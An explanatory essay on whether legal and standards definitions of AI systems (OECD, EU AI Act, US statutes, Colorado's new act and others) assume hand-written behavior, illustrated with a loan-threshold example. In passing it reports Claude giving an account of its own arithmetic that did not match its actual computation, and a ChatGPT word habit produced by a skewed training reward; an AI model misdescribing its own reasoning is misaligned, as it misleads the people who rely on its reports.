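# Whether legal definitions of AI systems assume explicitly programmed behavior

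## Written rules and learned behavior

Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence usually define an "AI system" first, then set out what the people who build, sell or use one must do and who is liable when it causes harm. For most of the history of computing, software followed instructions that programmers had written. Most AI in use today learns its behavior from data. Developers use an automatic process to adjust the system over many examples, then test it to find out what it can do. This raises the question of whether the legal definitions, and the duties attached to them, still assume that somebody wrote the behavior down.

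### From instructions to training

Written rules are instructions written by a person that determine what a system does for each input. For example, a tax calculator may apply one rate below a stated income and another above it. Anyone who can read the code can predict the result and, if it is wrong, find the faulty line. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a human specifically programmed it to. He contrasts the app with generative AI, whose own developers cannot explain at a precise level why the system produced one word rather than another.

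Learned behavior comes from fitting a model to data or rewards, without anyone writing it explicitly. The Council of Europe describes a machine learning algorithm as one that learns some of its steps instead of having them all specified in advance. People still write the other steps.

Suppose a bank wants to decide loan applications on monthly income alone, and holds records of six past borrowers. Those who earned 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 (thousands a month) defaulted. Those who earned 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 repaid. A programmer writes two instructions: set a threshold midway between the highest income that defaulted and the lowest that repaid, then approve anyone at or above the threshold and refuse anyone below it. The program calculates

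threshold = (2.0 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.5

and an applicant who earns 3.2 gets the loan. Now change one fact about the past, and let the borrower on 3.0 have defaulted. The highest defaulting income becomes 3.0, the lowest repaying income becomes 4.0, and the threshold moves to (3.0 + 4.0) / 2 = 3.5. The program refuses the applicant on 3.2, although no line of code changed. A reviewer who compared the source code before and after would find the two copies identical.

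The bank could have written "refuse anyone under 2.5" directly, and that program would make the same decision as the learned one for every applicant in the original records. But someone explaining a refusal would need only the code if the threshold was written directly, and would also need the records if it was learned.

In general, training automatically adjusts a model's numbers until its outputs score better on a chosen measure. The lending program can skip the gradual adjustment because nobody in its records who defaulted earned more than anybody who repaid. Real records overlap. If we add a borrower who earned 3.5 and defaulted to the original six, the midway instruction gives a threshold of 3.25. This gets two past borrowers wrong, since it approves the defaulter on 3.5 and refuses the good customer on 3.0. A threshold of 2.5 makes only the first mistake, and a threshold of 3.75 makes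 only the second. Because each makes one mistake, someone has to decide whether a default is worse than a lost customer. That decision sets the training objective, the measure the program uses to score its own attempts.

Weights are the numbers inside a model that are set during training and determine its outputs. The lending program has only one weight, the threshold. Current AI mostly uses neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected nodes, with a weight for the strength of each connection. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance. In the first stage of training a language model, the kind behind chatbots, the mistake is a bad prediction of the next fragment of text. Training repeats the correction over billions or trillions of examples.

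At that scale nobody can read the weights the way one can read the number 2.5. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude adds 36 and 59, although nobody had given it a procedure for addition. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A developer who relied on that answer would have misunderstood how the software worked. At the time, the researchers took a few hours to understand the pathways they could see for a prompt of a few dozen words, and those pathways were only a fraction of the whole computation.

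### What developers still write

Developers still specify parts of the system themselves. According to Amodei, they set the basic architecture, the broad type of data, and the training algorithm. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. In the lending program it is a single cut-off on income, so no number of records could teach the program to consider an applicant's debts. Developers also choose the training objective, as the overlapping records showed, and select the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, teams filter out harmful content and duplicates before initial training. In later stages they train the model further on examples picked for a purpose, or reward outputs that people prefer and penalize those they do not.

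Developers then build a product around the result. A model is the trained component, made up of an architecture and its weights. An AI system is the regulated whole, usually a model plus the software, interface and instructions around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. The boundary matters in law because some statutes place different obligations on those who supply models and those who supply systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents without finding clear, consistent definitions. It proposes counting only the weights and the architecture needed to run them as the model. Under that proposal, the model includes a small set of extra weights trained later and attached to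 the original, but not the setting that controls how the system picks among likely next words.

The system prompt, text that the developer places at the start of every conversation, is also outside the model. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* explains that staff revise it periodically to improve responses. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the published prompts for two versions of one Claude model. The newer prompt had a long added section against reproducing lyrics, poems or passages from books, and an instruction to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly".

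These sentences look like written rules, and identifiable people wrote them, but they do not fix what the system does for each input. The prompt enters the model as more text, and the weights determine what comes out, so a developer who writes "no song lyrics" still has to test whether the model complies. A filter, which blocks unwanted inputs or outputs, can be a written rule, such as one that rejects any answer containing a listed phrase, or a second learned component that developers trained on examples of bad answers.

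OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that ChatGPT learned with all of these written parts in place. After the launch of GPT-5.1, its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. Staff later noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The system prompt for that personality asked for playful language, which partly explained the habit, but the larger cause was a training reward meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread to conversations where the personality wasn't selected, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's outputs as training examples.

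To fix the problem, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so for that model the company added a written instruction in Codex, its coding tool. The episode was harmless and the account is OpenAI's own, but it is a well-documented case of behavior that nobody wrote or wanted. There was no faulty line of code to find, so staff found the source by comparing large numbers of outputs.

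### Scope and duties

The assumption that somebody wrote a system's behavior could appear in a law's definition of AI systems, or in the duties and tests that apply to systems the law covers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition. A definition limited to written rules would therefore exclude trained models from the Act. The duties and tests are the rules on who pays for harm, the audits, and the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it.

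A law's drafters might describe machine learning quite accurately in the article on definitions and then, many articles later, require a document that only someone who had written the system's rules could supply. A definition that includes trained models is therefore only weak evidence that the rest of the law suits them.

The answer may decide whether an injured person's claim can succeed. If a court expects proof of a programming error, the applicant on 3.2 has none to offer, because the code did what its author intended. An auditor needs to know whether to read code, examine training data or test outputs. Developers need to know what they must document before they build, and whether retraining on new records without changing the code creates a changed product that someone must reassess.

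### Three tests for a legal text

A law can refer to objectives set by humans without assuming that humans also wrote the rules for a system's behavior. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that a person specifies the objective of every machine learning system before learning begins, and goes through the main kinds of training to show it. This holds even for systems that learn from unlabeled data, since a researcher chose what the system should predict or reconstruct. But setting an objective is different from writing the behavior that results. The bank's programmer, for example, chose the midway instruction but did not choose 3.5. Whether a legal definition assumes programmed behavior therefore depends on whether its drafters distinguished the objective from the behavior and allowed for goals that nobody stated. The European Commission's guidelines allow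 for such goals by recognizing implicit objectives, which may arise from the training data and which an observer has to deduce from how the system behaves.

*Can anyone comply without a specification of behavior?* A specification is a statement, written before a product is built, of what the product must do, against which someone can check it. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents (2025)*, the more dynamic a system is, the less precisely anyone can specify it, but some requirements, such as avoiding conflicts of interest in commercial transactions, remain clear enough to build to and demonstrate. Compliance depends largely on what kind of specification the law demands. A bank can state in advance that its program should refuse no more than one in twenty of the applicants who would have repaid. This describes a result, and a trained model can meet it. If the law instead required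 the steps by which the program reaches each decision, it would require something that training does not produce.

Checking how a system behaves is the harder part. Hilbert estimates that a single full-length prompt to the now-retired GPT-4 has about 10 to the power of 640,000 possible inputs, so nobody can try them all. Ordinary software can also have an enormous number of possible inputs, but its written rules sort them into groups. A programmer who writes a tax calculator knows that it treats every income above a threshold the same way, and can test a few. A tester of a trained language model has no such assurance that similar questions will get similar answers.

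The literature is divided on whether an AI system's output can always be traced to a human choice. Hilbert holds that it can, through five layers: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's prompt, and the oversight after release. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems (2026)* takes nearly the opposite view, that "recursive human–machine co-production erases attribution", and adds that a system's behavior may reflect neither company policy nor any employee's intent.

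One side is mostly talking about causes and the other about intentions, so they disagree less than it seems. No one at OpenAI intended the goblins, and the company traced them to a reward that its own staff had set. Hilbert also accepts that unforeseeability weakens responsibility even when the causal chain is complete. Hilbert seems to be right about causes, though tracing them can take a lot of work and an outsider without access to the training data could hardly have done it. The doubters are right about intentions. When a legal text requires identifying the human choices that contributed to an output, this can usually be done, but often no one can be identified who decided on that particular output. The bank can rerun its program with the old record and show the applicant who earns 3.2 that a single earlier default made the difference, but it cannot name anyone who decided to refuse people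 who earn 3.2.

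## How laws and standards define an AI system

In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook aimed mainly at US legislative staff, Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) trace almost every definition of AI in current or proposed law to one of four families. They also found that drafters often copy older wording, unchanged or lightly edited, with little awareness of the assumptions behind it. If the drafters of an early definition in one of these families assumed that programmers write a system's behavior, copying could have carried that assumption into laws about chatbots.

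A definition imposes no duties of its own, so two of the three tests need adjusting. The test of whether drafters distinguished the objective from the behavior applies unchanged. The test about specifications becomes whether a developer can tell that a system is covered by the law without a written statement of how it will behave. The test about human choices becomes whether coverage depends on identifying a person who decided on the output, which it does not under any of the definitions below. The definitions differ in what they require of the objective and in how much weight they give to design.

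### Objectives defined by people

Many current definitions are based on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI in May 2019. *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues, reproduces the original text, which defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could serve "human-defined objectives" by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions, and so affect a real or virtual environment. It added that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

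This wording requires people to define the objective but doesn't specify who supplies the steps. A bank that wants few defaults and few lost customers has a human-defined objective whether its programmer types in a threshold of 2.5 or lets the program calculate one from past records. The OECD's experts had both methods in mind. Sun and colleagues report that the expert group's scoping paper described systems that turn what they perceive into models "manually or automatically", and allowed a model to be based on data, expert knowledge, or both.

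That scoping paper described an AI system as consisting of sensors, operational logic and actuators, which act on the world. A program that only calculates a credit score for the bank has no actuator, so Sun and colleagues conclude that on a strict reading it would not be an AI system by itself. In the scoping paper's diagram, however, a human can serve as the actuator, in this case the employee who approves or refuses the loan.

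Critics of the 2019 text have mostly objected to the term "human-defined". Custis, who served on an OECD expert group, points to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which AI models guide another model's training under principles that people wrote. In Custis's view, such principles are at least one level of abstraction above objectives, so people define the objectives only indirectly. Walker adds that developers increasingly design AI agents to define their own intentions.

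Neither point seems to take trained systems outside the old definition. If people set the objective of every machine learning system, as Hilbert argues, the phrase "human-defined objectives" excludes very little. The definition also requires only that a system *can* work toward such objectives, and a chatbot does so whenever a user types a request. A company could use the phrase to argue that a law doesn't cover its system, but the argument would probably be weak.

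### What the OECD changed in 2023

The OECD's governing council revised its definition of an AI system on November 8, 2023. The current text, in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", "infers, from the input ..." such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD said it made the changes to keep the definition technically accurate, especially for generative AI, and to encourage alignment with rules then under discussion in places such as the European Union and Japan.

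The OECD explained that a system's objectives are explicit where, for example, a developer programs them directly into it. They may be implicit where a person specifies only a set of rules, or where the system can learn new objectives. The OECD's example of the first kind of implicit objective is a self-driving system that is programmed to obey traffic rules but has no representation of their purpose, which is to protect lives. Its example of the second is ChatGPT, whose objectives nobody explicitly programmed. ChatGPT acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape further training.

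The two examples show that having an implicit objective differs from having learned behavior. In the OECD's traffic example, people wrote the rules but left the goal unstated, while in the lending program they stated the goal and training set the threshold. A tax calculator has a stated goal and written steps, and ChatGPT has, on the OECD's account, a partly unstated goal and learned behavior. Deleting "human-defined" therefore settled a doubt about who must set the goal. It didn't remove a requirement that people write the behavior, because the 2019 text never had one.

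The verb "infers" describes behavior more directly. According to the OECD, a system infers how to generate outputs when it computes an output by passing its input through one or more models and their underlying algorithms. The OECD gives the example of a neural network that receives the pixels of an image and returns a label for the object shown. But it also counts rules among the inputs that people may provide, and what it calls a model need not come from training. It is therefore unclear from the text whether a program that only applies written rules "infers" anything. The EU's AI Act uses the same verb, so the European Commission had to take a position on this question in its guidelines.

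The OECD made several smaller edits at the same time. It added "content" to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text, images or video. It replaced "real" with "physical", since virtual environments are real too. It added "adaptiveness after deployment" to acknowledge systems that keep changing in use, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user. It also dropped the words "designed to operate", because readers might have thought that one system's autonomy was meant to vary over time. That deletion removed the definition's only reference to design, though that was not the purpose.

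In the collection by Custis and colleagues, Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, criticizes the revision. She argues that the OECD inserted machine learning terms in confusing or inappropriate ways and made the definition less suitable than before.

The OECD published an explanatory memorandum on its definition in March 2024. The memorandum distinguishes more kinds of objectives, including some that are implicit in training data and others that are not fully known in advance. It describes machine learning as a way of producing models from data rather than from a person's explicit instructions. In a passage quoted by Sun and colleagues, it says the definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility for AI systems". The drafters left that to human actors and to each jurisdiction, so a legislature that copies the definition still has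 to decide who is responsible for an output that nobody chose.

### Where the older wording remains

Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition before the OECD revised it, and has kept it. *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) defines artificial intelligence at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The provision dates from January 1, 2021. According to Walker, Presidents Biden and Trump used it in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, including Biden's October 2023 order on safe AI, which Trump revoked in 2025.

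The same section defines machine learning as an application of AI that gives systems the ability to learn and improve automatically from data or experience, "without being explicitly programmed". This is the clearest evidence in any of the older texts that a definition of AI need not assume explicit programming. Congress enacted the definitions of AI and machine learning together and treated machine learning as a kind of AI, so it can hardly have thought that a human-defined objective implied human-programmed behavior.

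Congress added that AI systems "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner". The OECD's experts had allowed for models made manually or automatically, but Congress kept only the automated route. Read literally, the clause fits a trained model better than a list of typed instructions, so if the US definition leans either way, it leans toward learning. The lending program turns records into a threshold automatically, whereas a programmer who types 2.5 has done the analysis personally. The clause doesn't exclude every system built on written rules, since a robot that follows them may still build a map of a room automatically.

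The older phrase "human-defined objectives" also remains in technical standards. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), the international vocabulary standard, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for a given set of human-defined objectives. Like Congress, the standard defines machine learning separately, as a process of optimizing a model's parameters so that the model's behavior reflects data or experience. A 2025 draft amendment adds terms for generative AI. In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adapted its definition from the OECD and ISO/IEC texts but wrote "a given set of objectives", dropping "human-defined" ten months before the OECD did.

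The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, follows the revised text almost word for word, as does the EU's AI Act in the parts about objectives and inference. (Article 3(1) of the Act as enacted has "explicit or implicit objectives", although Custis lists the Act among the users of the 2019 wording.) California's general definition of AI, adopted in 2024, also refers to explicit or implicit objectives and to inferring outputs from input. Colorado's AI act of 2024, which never took effect, used the same formula.

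Walker wants Congress to update its definition and proposes the words "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", which would keep people responsible for the goal while allowing for the possibility that they may set it indirectly. Under any of these definitions, a developer can identify an AI system by its outputs and by the fact that it serves an objective. None of them requires a written specification of the system's behavior.

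### Learning, and likeness to human thought

The first US federal definition of AI is based partly on the ability to learn. Section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for 2019, which became law in August 2018, has five parts, and a system needs to fit only one of them. Cavello and colleagues print the full text. The first part covers systems that work in changing, unpredictable conditions with little human oversight, or that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to ...". The other parts cover systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, techniques "including machine learning" that approximate a cognitive task, systems "designed to think or act like a human, including cognitive architectures and neural networks", and systems designed to act rationally.

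This definition names machine learning and neural networks, and it covers any system that learns from data, so it is clearly not a definition of hand-written software. Under it, two programs that make identical decisions can be classified differently. The lending program that calculates its threshold from records arguably improves as it receives more of them. The program in which somebody typed 2.5 does not learn, so it would have to qualify under another part of the definition, and it might not.

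Three of the definition's five parts refer to something "designed" to imitate human thought, approximate a cognitive task or act rationally. A lawyer could object that a language model's developers designed it to predict text, and that its apparent reasoning was a by-product. This objection would rarely keep a trained system out of the definition, because the parts about learning and human-like tasks do not mention design.

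Mark Dalton, who analyzes section 238(g) in the handbook, thinks the Department of Defense chose comprehensiveness over precision. The definition was meant to give a very large department a common vocabulary and to support funding for AI, and breadth does little harm for those purposes. Its use has since spread beyond them. Walker points out that a 2022 statute on the government's own use of AI and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office both refer to it. He regards these references as mistakes because Congress had by then enacted the definition in the U.S. Code.

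Walker also considers it progress that the later US definition dropped comparisons with human beings. Recent laws in South Korea and Japan make such comparisons. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding language. It defines an AI system much as the OECD does, as one that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions for given objectives, with varying autonomy and adaptability. Japan's 2025 act on promoting AI research and use refers to technologies that artificially substitute for human cognition, inference and judgment, and to the information-processing systems that use them.

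Both definitions describe what a system can do by comparing it with a person, but don't specify how it came to do it. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken down from human specialists, can substitute for judgment as well as a neural network can. This wording is vague. It is hard to tell whether a program that compares an income with 2.5 makes a "judgment" or just does a subtraction, and knowing whether someone typed the number doesn't help. The answer matters little in Japan, because the act there mainly promotes research and use and carries no penalties. It matters more in South Korea, where the act puts duties on businesses that offer certain kinds of AI. There, the references to objectives and autonomy in the second definition somewhat narrow the range of systems covered.

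UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics combines the two approaches. In the passage that Custis and colleagues quote, AI systems combine models with algorithms to give "a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks". UNESCO, too, wrote with learning systems in mind. Read strictly, the "and" in this passage would exclude a system that performs cognitive tasks but cannot learn.

### Lists of techniques

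The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system more concretely, as software that was developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex and could generate outputs for human-defined objectives. The annex listed three groups of techniques: machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning; logic-based and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems and deductive engines; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods. The Commission would have had the power to update the list.

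Under this draft, a developer needed to know how a system was built but did not need a specification of its behavior. The draft's list included both written rules and learned behavior, with machine learning first. The EU's expert group had likewise written in 2019 that AI systems "can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model", a passage quoted in the review by Sun and colleagues.

The draft was too broad. "Statistical approaches" might cover an ordinary regression, and "search and optimization" might cover a delivery-route planner. Lawmakers argued over whether to regulate only certain techniques or any technique that people call AI, along with other software. The final act has no annex of techniques and relies on inference instead, so the dispute about simple rule-based programs shifted from what the list covers to what "infer" means.

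The United Kingdom's 2021 national security investment regulations define artificial intelligence in a way that covers both programming and training. The regulations require buyers to notify the government before acquiring certain companies in sensitive fields, including AI. They define AI as technology that enables "the programming or training" of a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret that data through automated processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, with a view to achieving a specific objective.

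Those regulations treat programming and training equally, so their drafters evidently knew that developers can produce a behavior either way. The word "specific" fits general-purpose language models less well, since a company may train one with no specific objective beyond usefulness. The company could still point to the objective it used in training, or to the tasks that customers set, so the word probably excludes little. The definition covers the technology that makes programming or training possible, which, read literally, could mean either the finished system or the tools that built it. Both readings give much the same answer for a regime concerned with who buys AI companies.

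### Tools that make or assist decisions

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal institutions since 2019, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", without defining AI. Its examples range from "rules-based systems" and regression to deep learning and neural networks. If a department used the bank's program to award a benefit, the directive would apply in the same way whether the threshold was typed in or calculated. Officials could tell that the directive applied from what the program is used for, without examining how it works.

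American legislators developed a similar approach in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill that was introduced in 2019 and again in 2022 but never passed. Cavello and colleagues remark that definitions based on technical capability needed rewriting after ChatGPT appeared, whereas the bill's definition did not. That is a good practical argument for the definition, but its limits have to come from elsewhere, usually from a list of the decisions that matter.

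Colorado has now moved from one approach to the other. Its 2024 act regulated "high-risk" AI systems and used the revised OECD wording. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act to June 30, 2026, and the AI company xAI then sued to stop it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new act replaces the requirements for risk management and impact assessment with notices, explanations and human review. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The firm warned when the governor signed it that the lawsuit might cause delay, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on November 20.

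The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) no longer uses the term "AI system". It regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output" that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention objectives, inference or autonomy. The main duties apply when the output materially influences a decision in a listed field, such as lending, employment, housing or health care. Both versions of the lending program fall within the act.

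The act excludes a long list of named tools, among them calculators, databases, firewalls and spell-checking. How a tool is built matters only for spreadsheets, which are excluded if a person has to analyze them and they "do not use machine learning, foundation models, or large language models". Davis Wright Tremaine describes the exclusions more broadly, as covering a range of technologies that lack machine learning. Under the spreadsheet exclusion, a loan officer who consults a spreadsheet with a threshold of 2.5 typed into a cell is using an excluded tool. If the spreadsheet instead calculates the threshold from data on past borrowers, it arguably uses machine learning, and the exclusion would not apply.

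Other parts of the act plainly show that the drafters expected trained models. Developers must describe the categories of training data, to the extent known, along with intended uses and known limitations. They must also tell their customers about material updates, which include changes to "model parameters". If a change in the records moves the bank's program from 2.5 to 3.5, the developer may have to report an update even though the code is the same. Developers can meet all of these requirements without a specification of behavior. The hardest requirement applies when a person asks for a human to review a refusal, because the reviewer must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". One sentence is enough to explain an income threshold, but it may be that no one can reliably supply this information for a large neural network.

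California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from the same day. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. This definition does not distinguish between written rules and learned behavior. The regulations exclude tools that only assist a human decision-maker, so they cover fewer uses than Colorado's act. Zweifel-Keegan notes that they also apply only to businesses covered by the state's underlying privacy law.

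Side by side, the definitions disagree much more about objectives than about how a system may acquire its behavior.

| Text | Status | Operative words or idea | Objective | Does the method of building matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Revised November 2023 | "human-defined objectives" | People define it | No |
| OECD, 2023; Council of Europe and California, 2024 | Current wording | "explicit or implicit objectives"; "infers" | May be unstated | Only through "infers" |
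| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 edition | Engineered system | People define it | No |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | In force since 2021 | Models formed "in an automated manner" | People define it | Leans toward learning |
| Section 238(g) | Law since 2018 | "learn from experience", among other routes | Only in one part, as "goals" | Learning is enough, but not necessary |
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Human intellectual abilities | "Given" | No |
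| Japan | 2025 | Substitutes for human cognition and judgment | Not mentioned | No |
| EU draft | 2021, superseded | Annex of techniques | People define it | Yes, but the list has both kinds |
| UK investment regulations | 2021 | "programming or training" | Specific | No, both named |
| Canada's directive | Since 2019 | "assists or replaces the judgment" | Not mentioned | No, both named |
| Colorado | From January 1, 2027 | "uses computation to generate output" | Not mentioned | Only for spreadsheets |
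| California privacy rules | From January 1, 2027 | Replaces human decision-making | Not mentioned | No |

### Did early drafters assume designed capabilities?

In a March 2026 review, Sun and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They write that early definitions rested on an unstated assumption that AI systems would carry out the tasks "for which they were explicitly designed and trained". They add that people understood a system's capabilities as the direct result of choices about design, training data and optimization. Later definitions, in their account, recognized capabilities that nobody had explicitly programmed or trained for.

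For the review, the researchers searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onward in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They excluded papers on specific applications and kept 37 of the 896 they screened. They also searched for official texts by hand through October 2025 and collected more than 80 definitions from governments, intergovernmental bodies, standards organizations and non-governmental groups. They focused on the EU, the United States and China, so their account of how definitions changed may not hold for Canada, Japan or South Korea.

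They also traced the definitions back to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which describes an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The OECD's experts adopted that description in 2019, and the EU, ISO/IEC and the US standards institute then drew on the OECD's work. In 2023 the OECD in turn revised its definition with the EU's negotiations in view. Because of this borrowing, similar wording in the older texts is weak evidence that their drafters independently reached the same view of how AI works. If "human-defined objectives" appears in both a federal statute and an international standard, that is largely one drafting decision repeated.

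According to the paper, early definitions assumed that systems would do what people had "designed and trained" them to do. That assumption is about intended capabilities, and someone can hold it while knowing that the behavior is learned. For example, a bank that trains a program to predict loan defaults expects it to predict them, but does not suppose that anyone wrote the threshold by hand.

The older texts give some support to the finding in this narrow form. In 2019 the OECD described systems "designed to operate" with some level of autonomy, and section 238(g) refers to design three times. The claim that early definitions assumed programmed behavior would be much harder to defend. In 2018 Congress made learning from data sets enough for a system to be covered, and in 2021 it defined machine learning by the absence of explicit programming. The OECD's experts allowed for models built by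 machine learning, and Canada listed neural networks alongside rules-based systems.

The evidence for a later change in thinking is weaker than it first appears. The review illustrates the change with two definitions of general-purpose AI, both proposed from outside government. The definition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, mentions "intended and unintended purposes", and the one by Gutierrez and colleagues includes tasks for which a system "was not intentionally and specifically trained". The review's most direct contrast between training and programming also comes from an advocacy group, the Center for Humane Technology, which described AI systems in 2024 as "more 'grown' or 'trained' than they are programmed". The OECD's revised definition allows for unstated objectives, which is a step in that direction, but neither it nor Colorado's new definition mentions unintended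 capabilities.

The omission matters little when deciding which systems a law covers, because a system with one intended use and a dozen unexpected abilities is still an AI system under all of these texts. An assumption about intended capabilities matters more when a duty depends on what the developer meant the system to do, as one already does in Colorado's act. Under that act, a developer owes a customer documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology, or otherwise supplied it under contract, to influence the kinds of decision that the act covers.

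## The exclusion of systems whose rules people wrote

The OECD's revised definition left it unclear whether a program that only applies written rules "infers" anything. The EU adopted that wording in Article 3(1) of its AI Act and added an explanation in the Act's preamble that excludes most such programs. A White House memorandum of April 2025 makes a similar distinction for US federal agencies. Under both the Act and the memorandum, a system whose behavior people have fully written down will usually not count as AI, so if anything the two texts assume that developers do not program an AI system's behavior. It is much less clear how they treat simple statistical models, or programs that reason from rules supplied by experts.

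### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The European Commission's guidelines split the definition into seven elements. An AI system (1) is machine-based, (2) is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, (3) may adapt after deployment, (4) has explicit or implicit objectives, (5) infers from its input how to generate outputs for those objectives, (6) produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and (7) can influence physical or virtual environments through those outputs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

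Most of these elements exclude very little. All software runs on machines. Adaptiveness means learning while in use, and the word "may" makes it optional, so a model whose weights never change after release can still qualify. The goal can be anything, stated or unstated. The list of outputs is open-ended, and an output only has to be capable of influencing something. *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, a legal analysis by Villalobos-Quesada published in September 2026, lists tax calculators and rule-based spell-checkers among its examples of ordinary software that meets these generic elements.

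On autonomy, the Commission says that a system has some independence if it produces an output that no human controlled manually or "explicitly and exactly specified". Someone could argue that this excludes a tax calculator, because its programmer specified every output exactly. But the Commission also gives an expert system as an example of autonomy, and says that this element concerns how a system interacts with its surroundings, whatever technique its developers chose. On that reading, autonomy is little more than automation, which ordinary software also has, so the distinction between AI systems and ordinary software depends almost entirely on inference.

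### Inference while building and while using

According to Recital 12 of the Act, the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons" to execute operations automatically. Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but create no duties themselves. In this recital, inference means both obtaining outputs and deriving models or algorithms from inputs or data. Engineers usually use the word only for the first, running a trained model on a new input.

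The Commission links the two meanings to phases in a system's life, with obtaining outputs belonging mainly to the use phase and deriving a model mainly to the building phase. The lending program differs from the program with a typed threshold only in that it derives its threshold of 2.5 from past records while the bank is building it. In use, both programs compare an applicant's 3.2 with 2.5.

The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as a reference to the building phase, and adds that an element of the definition may be present in one phase and absent from the other. This matters for trained models because, after training, a neural network with fixed weights carries out fixed arithmetic, and someone who looked only at the use phase might mistake it for a very long list of written rules.

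*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), which appeared before the guidelines, interprets the phrase in much the same way. In its example, a system that decides asylum claims is AI if it learned from data how to decide, but not if it applies rules that people wrote. A compiler (a program that translates code for a machine) is likewise not AI, however complex its logic. The paper also imagines a purely logical system that first works out its own method of deciding and then applies it. This would count as AI, but an informal survey of logicians did not support the idea that such a system could exist.

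Recital 12 complicates this exclusion by naming both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as techniques that enable inference. The latter infer from knowledge that people have encoded. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report calls this an apparent contradiction, because the recital excludes rules that humans define and then includes systems built from them. Hermanns and colleagues note that almost any program could be said to reason from a symbolic representation of its task, so the phrase needs a narrower reading than the literal one.

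### The Commission's four excluded groups

The guidelines list four groups of systems that may infer "in a narrow manner" but fall outside the definition because they have a limited capacity to analyze patterns and adjust their output.

Basic data processing best matches recital 12. These systems follow fixed instructions that people programmed, with no learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage. The Commission's examples include a database query for everyone who bought a product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a sales dashboard that displays totals and trends without recommending anything. The program in which a person typed the threshold of 2.5 belongs to this group.

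Systems based on classical heuristics use rules of thumb to find good approximate solutions. People wrote these rules too, although the results can be hard to predict.

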